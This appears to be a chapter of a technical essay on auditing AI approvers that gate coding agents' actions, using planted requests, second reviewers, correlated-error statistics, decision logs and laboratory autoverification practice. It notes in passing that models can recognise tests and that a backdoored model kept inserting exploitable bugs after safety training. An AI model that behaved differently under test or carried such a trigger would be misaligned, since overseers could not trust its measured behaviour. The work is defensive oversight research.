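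A model might also recognise a test without having seen it before. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, did clearly better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models may be better at it. Recognition biases the measured miss rate only if the approver also judges tests differently from real cases, and that experiment didn't involve approvers. But training can make a model's behaviour depend on a cue. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when a trigger was present, and it kept doing so after safety training.

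The owner can test for giveaways by mixing 100 planted requests with 100 real ones and having a model guess which are which. Random guessing would usually get 43% to 57% right. If the model gets 65% right, something distinguishes the planted requests, perhaps a repository called "test-repo". The owner can replace that name with an ordinary one and see whether the approver's verdicts change. A real request with one altered sentence should be the hardest to recognise as planted, since nearly everything in it is genuine.

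Even good cases go out of date as agents get new tools and users give them different work. GAO found that TSA took two to seven years to implement new explosive-detection standards, and in the meantime a machine could meet its old requirements and still miss a newer threat. An owner can regularly add recent requests to the planted set and keep some old ones for comparison. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when screeners catch close to 90% of them. Replacing easy cases will lower the score even if the reviewer hasn't changed, so an owner who does this with a model should run the old version of the model on the new set to get a new baseline.

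No planted set covers mistakes nobody has thought of, so random audits are still necessary. In August 2026, Wu noticed that the assistant had invented a label for a source's reliability in a routine report. None of the observer's five rules covered this, so Wu added a sixth the same day and used the report to test it.

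## Second reviewers and shared errors

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant, as Wu did by reading a report that the automatic observer had passed. This is easy to arrange with models, because software can send every request to two of them. When their verdicts differ, the organisation knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the right answer.

In the earlier example, the approver receives 10,000 requests a day, misses five of the 50 bad ones and wrongly blocks 40 acceptable ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose errors were independent of the approver's, would object on average to 4.5 of the five misses and to about 40 acceptable requests that the approver had allowed. About one in ten of its objections would therefore concern a bad approval, whereas only about one in 2,000 approvals is bad overall. Someone could find most of the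 approver's misses by examining about 45 requests a day instead of the 9,915 it approved.

Now suppose the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the approver and misses four of the five bad requests the approver lets through each day. It still objects to about 40 acceptable requests, so its objections fall only from about 45 a day to 41, well within the usual chance variation. Anyone counting disagreements would think the two reviewers were still checking each other, although the second now catches one of the approver's misses a day instead of four or five.

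### Requests that are hard for everyone

An approver can also share errors with the agent whose actions it reviews. Let *b* be the chance that the agent proposes a bad action on a given task, and *t* the chance that the approver misses it. Both vary from task to task. If the two make their mistakes independently on any one task, the probability that a bad action gets through, averaged over all tasks, is:

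P(escape) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are the averages of *b* and *t*. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the approver tends to miss errors on the same tasks that the agent tends to get wrong. Suppose half of an agent's tasks state their limits clearly and half are vague:

| | Clear tasks | Vague tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a bad action (*b*) | 1% | 19% | 10% |
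| Approver misses a bad action (*t*) | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Both happen | 0.05% | 6.65% | 3.35% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2%, but 3.35% of tasks end in a bad action that gets through. The extra 1.35 percentage points are the covariance. This can happen even if the agent and the approver have nothing in common, because vague tasks are hard for both.

The idea of shared errors comes from research on running several versions of a program and taking the majority's answer. In the 1985 NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee modelled what happens when some inputs are harder than others for every programming team. The model predicts that even teams that never communicate will produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested for independence in *An Experimental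 Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written separately to one specification at two universities. Each program was extremely reliable over a million tests, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicted.

Ghanem describes two similar experiments from 2026 with coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had agents write 48 versions of the program that Knight and Leveson had used. Shared failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

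Ghanem measures shared error with the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = P(escape) / (agent's error rate × approver's miss rate on planted errors)

This equals the approver's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted by someone else. In the example, if the planted errors are divided evenly between clear and vague tasks, the ratio is 33.5%/20%, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the approver fail independently. A ratio below 1 is possible if the approver is especially good at catching the kinds of error the agent makes.

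Estimating the ratio takes many cases. If an approver misses 12 of 60 planted errors and 20 of 60 agent errors, the ratio is 1.7, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, which includes 1, the value expected if the errors are independent. With four times as many cases and the same miss rates, the interval is about 1.2 to 2.3. A high ratio may also mean only that the planted errors were easier to spot. The owner can check this by giving both sets to an unrelated reviewer. If that reviewer's ratio is also about 1.7, the agent's errors are probably harder for everyone to spot.

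### What 1,053 testers and a model both missed

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands shows how far a model's misses overlapped with people's. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
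| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the model had missed commands independently, we would expect about 100 joint misses (116 × 910/1,053). There were 110, or 1.10 times as many. People missed 86.4% of all the commands, so this ratio would have been only 1.16 even if they had missed all 116 that the model missed. A ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the misses were independent.

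The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed (5%), compared with 13.6% of all commands. If the testers' errors were independent of the model's, we would expect them to catch about 16, and chance alone would produce six or fewer less than 1% of the time. But with so few catches, the 95% interval for the 5% figure runs from about 2% to 11%, so the testers may have caught these commands nearly as often as the rest, or almost never. Even that interval assumes that the 116 misses are independent. If many testers saw the same command, the misses may come from only a few distinct commands and be weak evidence about any others.

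The testers and the model missed some of the same commands, probably because those commands looked less dangerous than the others. Fatigue doesn't explain the overlap, since the testers caught fewer commands later in a session but the model's catch rate stayed flat.

These testers would make poor second reviewers more because they caught so few commands than because they shared the model's errors. Adding a tester's check after the model's would have reduced the model's misses from 116 to 110. Even if the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, about 100 would have remained. The model caught 800 of the 910 commands that the testers missed.

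### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The agreement rate was higher for two models from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. It was also higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 13 points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger.

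An approver that can only allow or block has just one possible wrong answer to each request, so two approvers that are both wrong always agree. It therefore matters how often they are wrong on the same request. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

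Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

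Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the design-effect formula used for clustered audit samples, the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

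Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether models with different designs make the same errors. They compared fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that Beno also tested as an approver, on 5,003 marking decisions. Jev gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a model similar to Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the three companies also repeated the errors.

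Some of this overlap may reflect a marking convention that nobody explained to the models. On six of the seven sets that used rating scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower average marks than the human raters. But the overlap limits what a second model can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated having a decision model pass the cases it was unsure about to a language model. Even with the best possible cut-off, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

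### Does another vendor help?

A less similar reviewer isn't necessarily a better choice, because it may make more mistakes of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two reviewers have miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

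Suppose the approver misses 10% of bad requests and its owner is considering three second reviewers:

| Second reviewer | Its miss rate | Correlation with approver | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vendor | 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| Another vendor, equally accurate | 10% | 0.35 | 4.2% |
| Another vendor, less accurate | 20% | 0.35 | 6.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

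Findings differ on how much sharing a vendor raises the correlation between models' errors. Kim and colleagues found a modest effect after adjusting for accuracy, and Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families consistently lowers the correlation. But when Hossain and colleagues compared six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40. Among the smaller models they tested, sharing a family raised the correlation on one dataset and lowered it on another. These results may be compatible, because the leading companies' best models may share so many of their remaining mistakes that having the same vendor adds little to the correlation, while weaker models vary more.

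None of the studies found that two strong models from different vendors make close to independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues came closest by pairing leading models with small open-weight ones, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best.

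These experiments tested judges of answers and claims, not approvers of an agent's actions. Missing information is another source of shared error for approvers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the approver usually didn't receive the rule that made an action bad. A second model given the same input would also lack that rule, even if it came from another vendor.

Testing candidates is therefore a better way to choose a second reviewer than looking at their vendors. Suppose audits have found 40 bad requests that the approver allowed. If one candidate blocks 8 of them and another blocks 18, the one that blocks 18 is more useful, whoever made it, provided it doesn't also block too many acceptable requests.

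Models from another vendor also change on different dates, an advantage that these studies didn't measure. Suppose an update raises the approver's miss rate from 10% to 50%, so that it misses 25 bad requests a day instead of five. An independent second reviewer that still misses 10% would now object to about 62 approvals a day instead of 45, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. If the update also made the second reviewer miss the same additional requests, its objections would hardly change. Tracking these objections also helps explain a drop in the approver's blocks, which can mean either that it misses more bad requests or that it wrongly blocks fewer acceptable ones. If the update only halved the approver's false blocks, the second reviewer's objections would stay about the same, as long as the two seldom block the same acceptable requests.

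### When a product reviews its own code

When an AI product reviews an AI-written change on GitHub, it has usually written that change itself. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 2.8 million AI-written pull requests and found 248,641 where both the writer and a reviewer were identifiable AI products. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. People may also have reviewed some of these changes, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest.

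Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted how many comments each reviewer left:

| Average comments per pull request | On its own product's changes | On other products' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's changes. This seems to count against the idea that products go easy on themselves, but the data can't show whether same-product reviewers miss more bugs, because nobody knows which changes contained bugs. A reviewer can leave eight comments and still miss the one serious bug. The gap also comes mainly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the changes may have differed in size, language and project.

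Same-product reviews also started later, after a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for reviews by a different product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb attribute this mostly to Copilot, which is slow to start and does most of the same-product reviews. Many reviews lacked usable timestamps. The 4,773 pull requests with both kinds of review would allow a fairer comparison, because both reviewers saw the same change. Even then, two products may run on the same underlying model, and GitHub's public records rarely show which model a product used.

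### Alarms that need no answer key

Disagreements between two reviewers can prove that at least one falls below a standard, even when nobody knows which verdicts are right. Suppose an organisation requires each of two approvers to be right at least 98% of the time, and they disagree on 50 of 1,000 requests. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least 50 mistakes, and at least one of them has made 25 or more. That is an error rate of at least 2.5%, which fails the requirement.

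Corrada-Emmanuel extends this reasoning to more than two possible verdicts. A program goes through every possible split of the right answers among the verdicts and checks whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no split allows this, the program raises an alarm, which is never false as long as right answers exist. The program can't identify which judge failed.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders judged 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they couldn't both have been right more than half the time on every type of verdict, but the published counts allow it if the first answer was really better in 4 pairs, the second was better in 16, and 5 were ties. The method is sound, but it shouldn't have raised an alarm in this example.

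When bad requests are rare, meeting a standard for overall accuracy is weak evidence that an approver catches them. Two approvers that allow every request would miss all the bad ones, but both would meet the standard and they would never disagree.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors even when two models agree. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check proves that both models accepted at least 6% of the false claims. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, like saying that 61 is more than 72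 and not less. The check misses these errors because each model's answers are consistent.

An owner could test approvers the same way, by asking whether the user permitted a force-push and, separately, whether the user left it unauthorised. An approver that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. But the check misses the error if an approver always takes "clean up the PR" as permission, because it will answer yes and then no, as will a second approver with the same misunderstanding. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. It catches fewer when models have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because their mistakes rarely contradict each other.

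Agreement statistics can also make a group of reviewers look better as it gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by only some of their ten judges by reversing the right answers on comparisons where those judges strongly supported the losing answer. With 20% of the answers reversed, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges appeared to be worth 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4. Yet strong majorities were right only 79% of the time.

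### Judging before seeing the verdict

People and models learn differently, so Ghanem expects a person's mistakes to overlap less with a model's than another model's would. But people lose some of this independence if they see the model's verdict before reaching their own. In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed about 65% of the automated aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges and map in front of them were correct.

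Suppose a model has allowed 100 bad requests, and a person judging them without seeing the model's decisions would block 40. If seeing the word "approved" leads the person to let 25 of those through, the review catches only 15 of the model's misses. The person and the model also agree more often in the log, which a manager could mistake for an improvement in the model.

The remedy is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the model's. In a 2021 experiment that Ghanem cites, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced their over-reliance on it, though participants liked those designs least. Ghanem treats the remedy's effect on shared errors as a hypothesis to test. If it's right, a person's coincident-failure ratio will be higher when they see the model's verdict before recording their own.

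If the person records a judgement both before and after seeing the model's verdict, the owner can count how many planted bad requests the person first blocked, then let through after seeing that the model had allowed them. A person who reverses most of their correct blocks adds little to the model's review. Judging requests before seeing the verdict takes longer, though, so it may be practical only for a sample.

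If an audit sample contains only approvals, the auditor knows the approver's verdict on every item, even when the form hides it. Estimating the miss rate already requires checking blocked requests, so the organisation can shuffle them in with the approvals without adding work. It should also hide the approver's stated reasons until the auditor has decided, since a model can write a persuasive reason for a wrong verdict.

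## Building an approver whose failure shows

An auditor can judge a request before seeing the verdict only if the software has kept the request as the approver received it. The organisation has to plan for that and decide what the software will compute from its records, which results will trigger action, and who will act. A gap at any of these steps can hide a failure even if the others work.

OpenAI's security team has such a chain for the company's own use of Codex. According to OpenAI, when security software flags something unusual that Codex did, an AI agent reads Codex's logs to work out what the user and Codex were trying to do, then reports to the team. This should work well for a command that looks strange. But deleting some old branches looks like ordinary housekeeping, so it might never trigger the alert that gets the log read.

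### What to record about each decision

Suppose the approver wrongly allows the branch deletion. A useful record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry for the branch deletion | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Reached the approver; no exemption applied | An exemption that covers too much |
| Request as seen | The command, the user's messages and the project's instructions, exactly as the approver received them | A missing fact or a lost instruction |
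| Approver version | Identifiers for the model, its prompt and its rules | A bad update |
| Verdict | Allow (the other options are "block" and "cannot tell") | A shift in the approver's threshold |
| Rule applied | "The user asked for the deletion" | A missing or badly worded rule |
| Quoted authorisation | "clean up old branches" | Misread consent |
| Evidence consulted | List of branches; no check of who uses them | Approval without looking |

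The approver supplies the verdict, the rule and the quotation, and the software fills in the rest of the record. The gate should also write a short record for each action that skips the approver, naming the permission rule that allowed it to, so that auditors can sample those actions too.

A quotation is more useful than the authorisation rating in Codex's log, because software can check the quotation against the user's messages. Quotations also make misread permissions easier to find. For example, an auditor can list every deletion that the approver justified with the words "clean up" and judge them together.

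An approver model may quote a sentence that had no effect on its verdict. The owner can test for this by removing the quoted sentence and replaying the request. If the approver still allows a branch to be deleted when the user's remaining messages don't mention branches, the quotation wasn't the basis for the approval. Some requests will rightly be approved again because the user gave permission twice, so a person should read a few of them before drawing conclusions.

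"Cannot tell" should be a separate verdict because a block and a lack of information call for different responses. If the approver can't tell who owns a set of branches, the user can probably answer in a few seconds. The College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) has a comparable rule for software that releases test results. The software must hold a result for a person if it carries a warning flag the software doesn't recognise.

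The "cannot tell" verdict needs its own planted cases. The owner can make these by removing the sentence that distinguishes the two requests in a matched pair, so that "cannot tell" becomes the right answer to both. An approver that still answers "allow" or "block" is guessing.

Too many referrals would bring back the interruptions the model was supposed to remove. If the approver refers 1% of requests, a session of 30 requests has a 26% chance of at least one interruption. Laboratories have had the same problem. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, software released 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of whole tubes, presumably because one held test holds up the whole tube.

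Recording a rule and a quotation for every request would slow down every approval, because auto mode's fast stage currently outputs only one word. It would be faster to record them only for requests that reach the reasoning stage, plus a random sample of the others. For the sampled requests, the entries would describe the reasoning stage's judgement, which may differ from the fast stage's.

### How laboratories let software release results

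*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes how a technician and then a clinical biochemist used to read a blood-test result before it went to a doctor. As the number of tests grew, the people reading them got tired and made mistakes (*Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination*). Many laboratories now use autoverification, in which software compares each result with limits the laboratory has chosen, releases the results that pass and holds the rest for a person. A miss is a result that the software released but should have held.

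The software applies fixed rules, such as holding every result above a certain number, so it is easier to test than a language model. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, tell Croatian laboratories to test it with invented results just above, just below and exactly at each limit. Staff then compare the software's verdicts with their own on real results. They should check especially carefully any result that the software passed and a person did not.

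A large Chinese laboratory made this comparison part of its daily work. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, describe a system that automatically issued about 80,000 reports a day. Each new rule starts as "pending verification", and staff confirm that it does what they intended. Of 833 rules, 782 passed and the laboratory deleted 51, often because of errors such as a letter in the wrong case.

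Each time the software passes a report and a person issues it unchanged, a counter goes up by one. The software may release that kind of report by itself only when every test on it has reached a set number, such as 3,000 or 5,000. If a person changes a result that the software passed, and gives a faulty or missing rule as the reason, the counter returns to zero and automatic release stops.

This procedure catches omissions that testing the rules one by one would miss. Six of the 30 kinds of test needed new or changed rules at the counting stage. For cortisol, a hormone whose level varies over the day, nobody had written a rule about when the sample was taken.

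But the software shows staff a green barcode when a report passes, and people tend to accept a verdict they have already seen. Staff could have left 3,000 reports unchanged because they checked each one and agreed, or because they clicked through without checking. Once release is automatic, staff also stop reading the released reports, so they have fewer chances to make the correction that would reset the counter. A coding gate could use the same kind of counter, but it should hide the approver's verdict until the person has decided.

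A count of requests isn't enough by itself to validate an approver. Jin and colleagues cite a Chinese standard that calls for at least three months of validation, 50,000 reports, or both. A gate that receives 25,000 requests a day would reach 50,000 in two days, before it had handled any of the jobs people run only at the end of the month.

### Stopping and restarting

The College of American Pathologists expects laboratories to validate autoverification at the start, at least once a year, and after any change that could affect it. The computer must mark which results it released and when. Staff must be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

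Its most useful rule for approvers concerns quality-control samples, which have known values and which staff run through the machines. A laboratory may use autoverification only if these samples have given acceptable results recently enough. If a control sample fails, or nobody has run one in time, automatic release has to stop, so the laboratory doesn't have to wait for a doctor to notice something odd.

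Under the international standard for medical laboratories, a laboratory whose control fails must also evaluate the patient results it produced after the last successful control, according to NATA's *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023), a summary by Australia's accreditation body. If it has to revise a result, it tells the people who received it. The control samples should resemble patients' samples and have values near the limits where a doctor's decision would change, which is also good advice for planted requests.

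Restarting takes more authority than stopping. Under one American hospital group's *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process*, automatic release stays off until a department manager or laboratory director approves turning it back on. NATA also says the standard requires naming the person who can authorise work to resume.

### How well autoverification works

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on autoverification software at a hospital in Beijing. In a five-day trial, the software passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists rechecked 151 of those it passed and found no misses. Over the next three months, the software passed 75.2% of 57,488 specimens. Gao and colleagues then relaxed some limits that had held back too many acceptable results. The pass rate rose to 77.8%, and the median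 time to produce a result fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6.

Finding no misses in a sample of 151 passed specimens is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. At a 2% rate, more than 850 of the specimens that passed in the next three months would have been misses. The follow-up after relaxing the limits measured only the pass rate and speed, so it couldn't show whether misses had increased.

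Jin and colleagues report that their system issued over 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint. The lack of complaints is reassuring about errors that a doctor would notice and report, but it is weaker evidence about plausible wrong numbers, which a doctor may have no reason to doubt. Laboratories are therefore a better example of how to organise monitoring than of how to measure missed errors.

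### Triggers that only count blocks

Coding agents already have automatic triggers, but these respond to blocked actions. For example, auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if there is no one to ask. Anthropic intends this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, according to OpenAI.

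These triggers can also reveal an approver that has become far too strict, because it will soon block three requests in a row. An approver that has become too lenient sets them off less often, and one that allows everything never does. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at something bad, and the approver judges each independently. If the approver blocks 83% of bad requests, it blocks all three attempts and sets off the trigger 57% of the time. If an update lowers that rate to 50%, the trigger fires only 12.5% of the time, and in the other cases at least one attempt succeeds.

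User feedback has a similar bias. OpenAI's Codex lets users open a list of recent denials and approve one for a single retry, which gives them an easy way to object to a false block. A command to mark a past approval as wrong would take little work to add. It would produce few reports, but each would come with a complete decision record.

The missing counterpart is a trigger based on bad requests that the approver allows. Planted cases can supply it, in the way that control samples do in a laboratory:

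- If the approver allows too many of the planted bad requests, the gate stops relying on that version.
- If no planted test has finished recently, the gate does the same.

The second condition matters because a broken test produces no failing results, so an owner who hears nothing might otherwise assume that the approver had passed.

A laboratory that suspends autoverification can go back to reading results by hand, but the owner of a gate that handles 25,000 requests a day can't find 500 reviewers overnight. The owner has to choose a realistic fallback beforehand, such as the last version of the approver that passed the test or an approver from another vendor. If neither is available, the gate could hold irreversible actions and let the rest continue.

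### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive purposes listed in Annex III and AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. An approver of ordinary shell commands probably isn't high-risk, but a model that decided whether to reclaim someone's unemployment benefits, as MiDAS did in Michigan, probably would be.

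Four articles are relevant to logs and human oversight. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it |
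| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system operates.

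None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation published in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026)). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers providers and deployers. Some recent work still uses the original date, including *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which states that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

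Article 12 does not specify how detailed a log must be. European standards bodies are supposed to specify this, but by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and delegation. On that view, the decision record should also include who answered each "cannot tell" and whether that person could have overruled the approver.

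Even a company outside the Act's scope might keep records for the six-month minimum, because an auditor who discovers a blind spot can look for earlier examples only as far back as the records go.

### A plan for 25,000 requests a day

Take the gate from the audit example, where the approver misses eight or nine of the 50 bad requests each day and blocks about 141 requests in total. Permission rules let another 58,000 actions run without review, roughly the proportion that Amazon reported for Kiro. The owner could combine the checks like this:

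| Check | When | What triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 planted pairs | For each new version, and every morning | 48 or more misses, a similar rise in false blocks, or no finished test in 24 hours | Software returns to the last version that passed; the engineer on call investigates |
| Ten planted requests through the live gate | Daily | One skips the approver or arrives without the user's messages | Engineer on call |
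| Chart of blocks for each kind of request | Daily | A cumulative-sum alarm | Engineer on call |
| Another vendor's model reviews every approval | Continuously | It objects | Auditor reads the request |
| Audit of 100 approvals of one kind | Daily, rotating through 20 kinds | A bad approval | Auditor searches for similar ones; the gate's owner changes the rules |
| Replay of exempted actions through the approver | When someone adds a permission rule, and monthly | The approver would have blocked some | The gate's owner keeps, narrows or removes the rule |

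The approver normally misses 17% of the planted bad requests, or 34 of the 200. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would reach the trigger of 48 misses by chance. If the miss rate rose to 30%, a single run would reach it about 97% of the time.

The plan needs about one full-time auditor. If the second model has the same error rates as the approver, it will flag about 100 acceptable approvals a day, as well as some of the bad ones. Adding the 100 approvals in the rotating audit and about 40 exempted actions brings the total to about 240 checks a day, or eight hours at two minutes each.

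In a real plan, the last column should contain people's names. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Ghanem argues that even where machines can check each other, people should keep authority over what the system is supposed to do, accountability for the results, and the power to halt it. Here the gate's owner would hold all three, and only the owner could put a suspended version back into use.

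### Three failures under this plan

Suppose an update raises the approver's miss rate from 17% to 50%. The new version would miss about 100 of the 200 planted bad requests, above the limit of 48, so the gate would never start using it. If the vendor changed the model on its own servers without announcing it, the next morning's test would catch the change. By then the approver might have allowed 25 bad requests in a day instead of eight or nine. The chart of blocks would have taken five or six days to show the change, because the daily total would fall only from about 141 to 125.

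After switching back, the software replays every approval since the last successful test through the old version. The old version blocks about 141 requests a day, so an auditor would have to read at most roughly that many for each day of the fault. Anyone who lost a branch or a job should hear about it while a backup still exists. If the vendor has retired the old version, the second vendor's model can do the replay and take over the gate.

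A stable blind spot takes longer to find. In the earlier example, five of the 125 job cancellations that the approver allows each day are bad. The planted cases don't include this mistake, the chart stays level, and the other vendor's model makes the same mistake. The rotating audit would reach cancellations within 20 working days, or ten on average, and would almost certainly find a bad one then. By that time, the approver would have allowed about 50 more bad cancellations. If the auditor spread the same 100 daily checks over all approvals, a bad cancellation would turn up only about once in 50 days.

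The decision record is most useful after that discovery. The auditor can search it for every approval that quotes "cancel my job" but was made without information about who owned the job. Six months of records could turn up about 900 bad cancellations. The approver's owner then adds the rule, has the approver receive the job owner's name, and writes planted cases about cancellations so that the morning test covers this mistake too.

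A wide exemption doesn't change the approver's own figures. Suppose a team allows every command that begins with "python", and 5,000 requests a day stop reaching the approver. If these requests are as risky as the rest, ten of them are bad, and all ten now run. The approver still performs well on the planted pairs, and its block rate on the remaining requests stays the same, so a chart that adjusts for the number of requests gives no alarm.

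A new rule triggers the software to replay one day's exempted commands through the approver without running them. The approver would block about 28 of the 5,000, including eight of the ten bad ones, and the auditor can read all 28 in under an hour. The owner can then replace the rule with one that allows only particular scripts. Giving every rule an expiry date would also help. At Jin and colleagues' laboratory, the software deletes a new rule that hasn't passed verification within ten days.

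### If the model is already better than people

Anthropic's approver caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than its paid testers did. One reason for a company to still spend eight hours a day checking the approver is that the 89% comes from testing one version on one set of commands. A company that relies on that figure needs some way to learn when it no longer holds.

The objection is stronger against the fallback. Even after the bad update in the example, the approver would block half of the bad requests. People as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would block far fewer, so having them approve requests instead would make things worse. The comparison is rough because the two groups of requests differ, but it supports returning to an earlier version of the model and giving people few enough requests that they have time to read them.

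### If the indicators become targets

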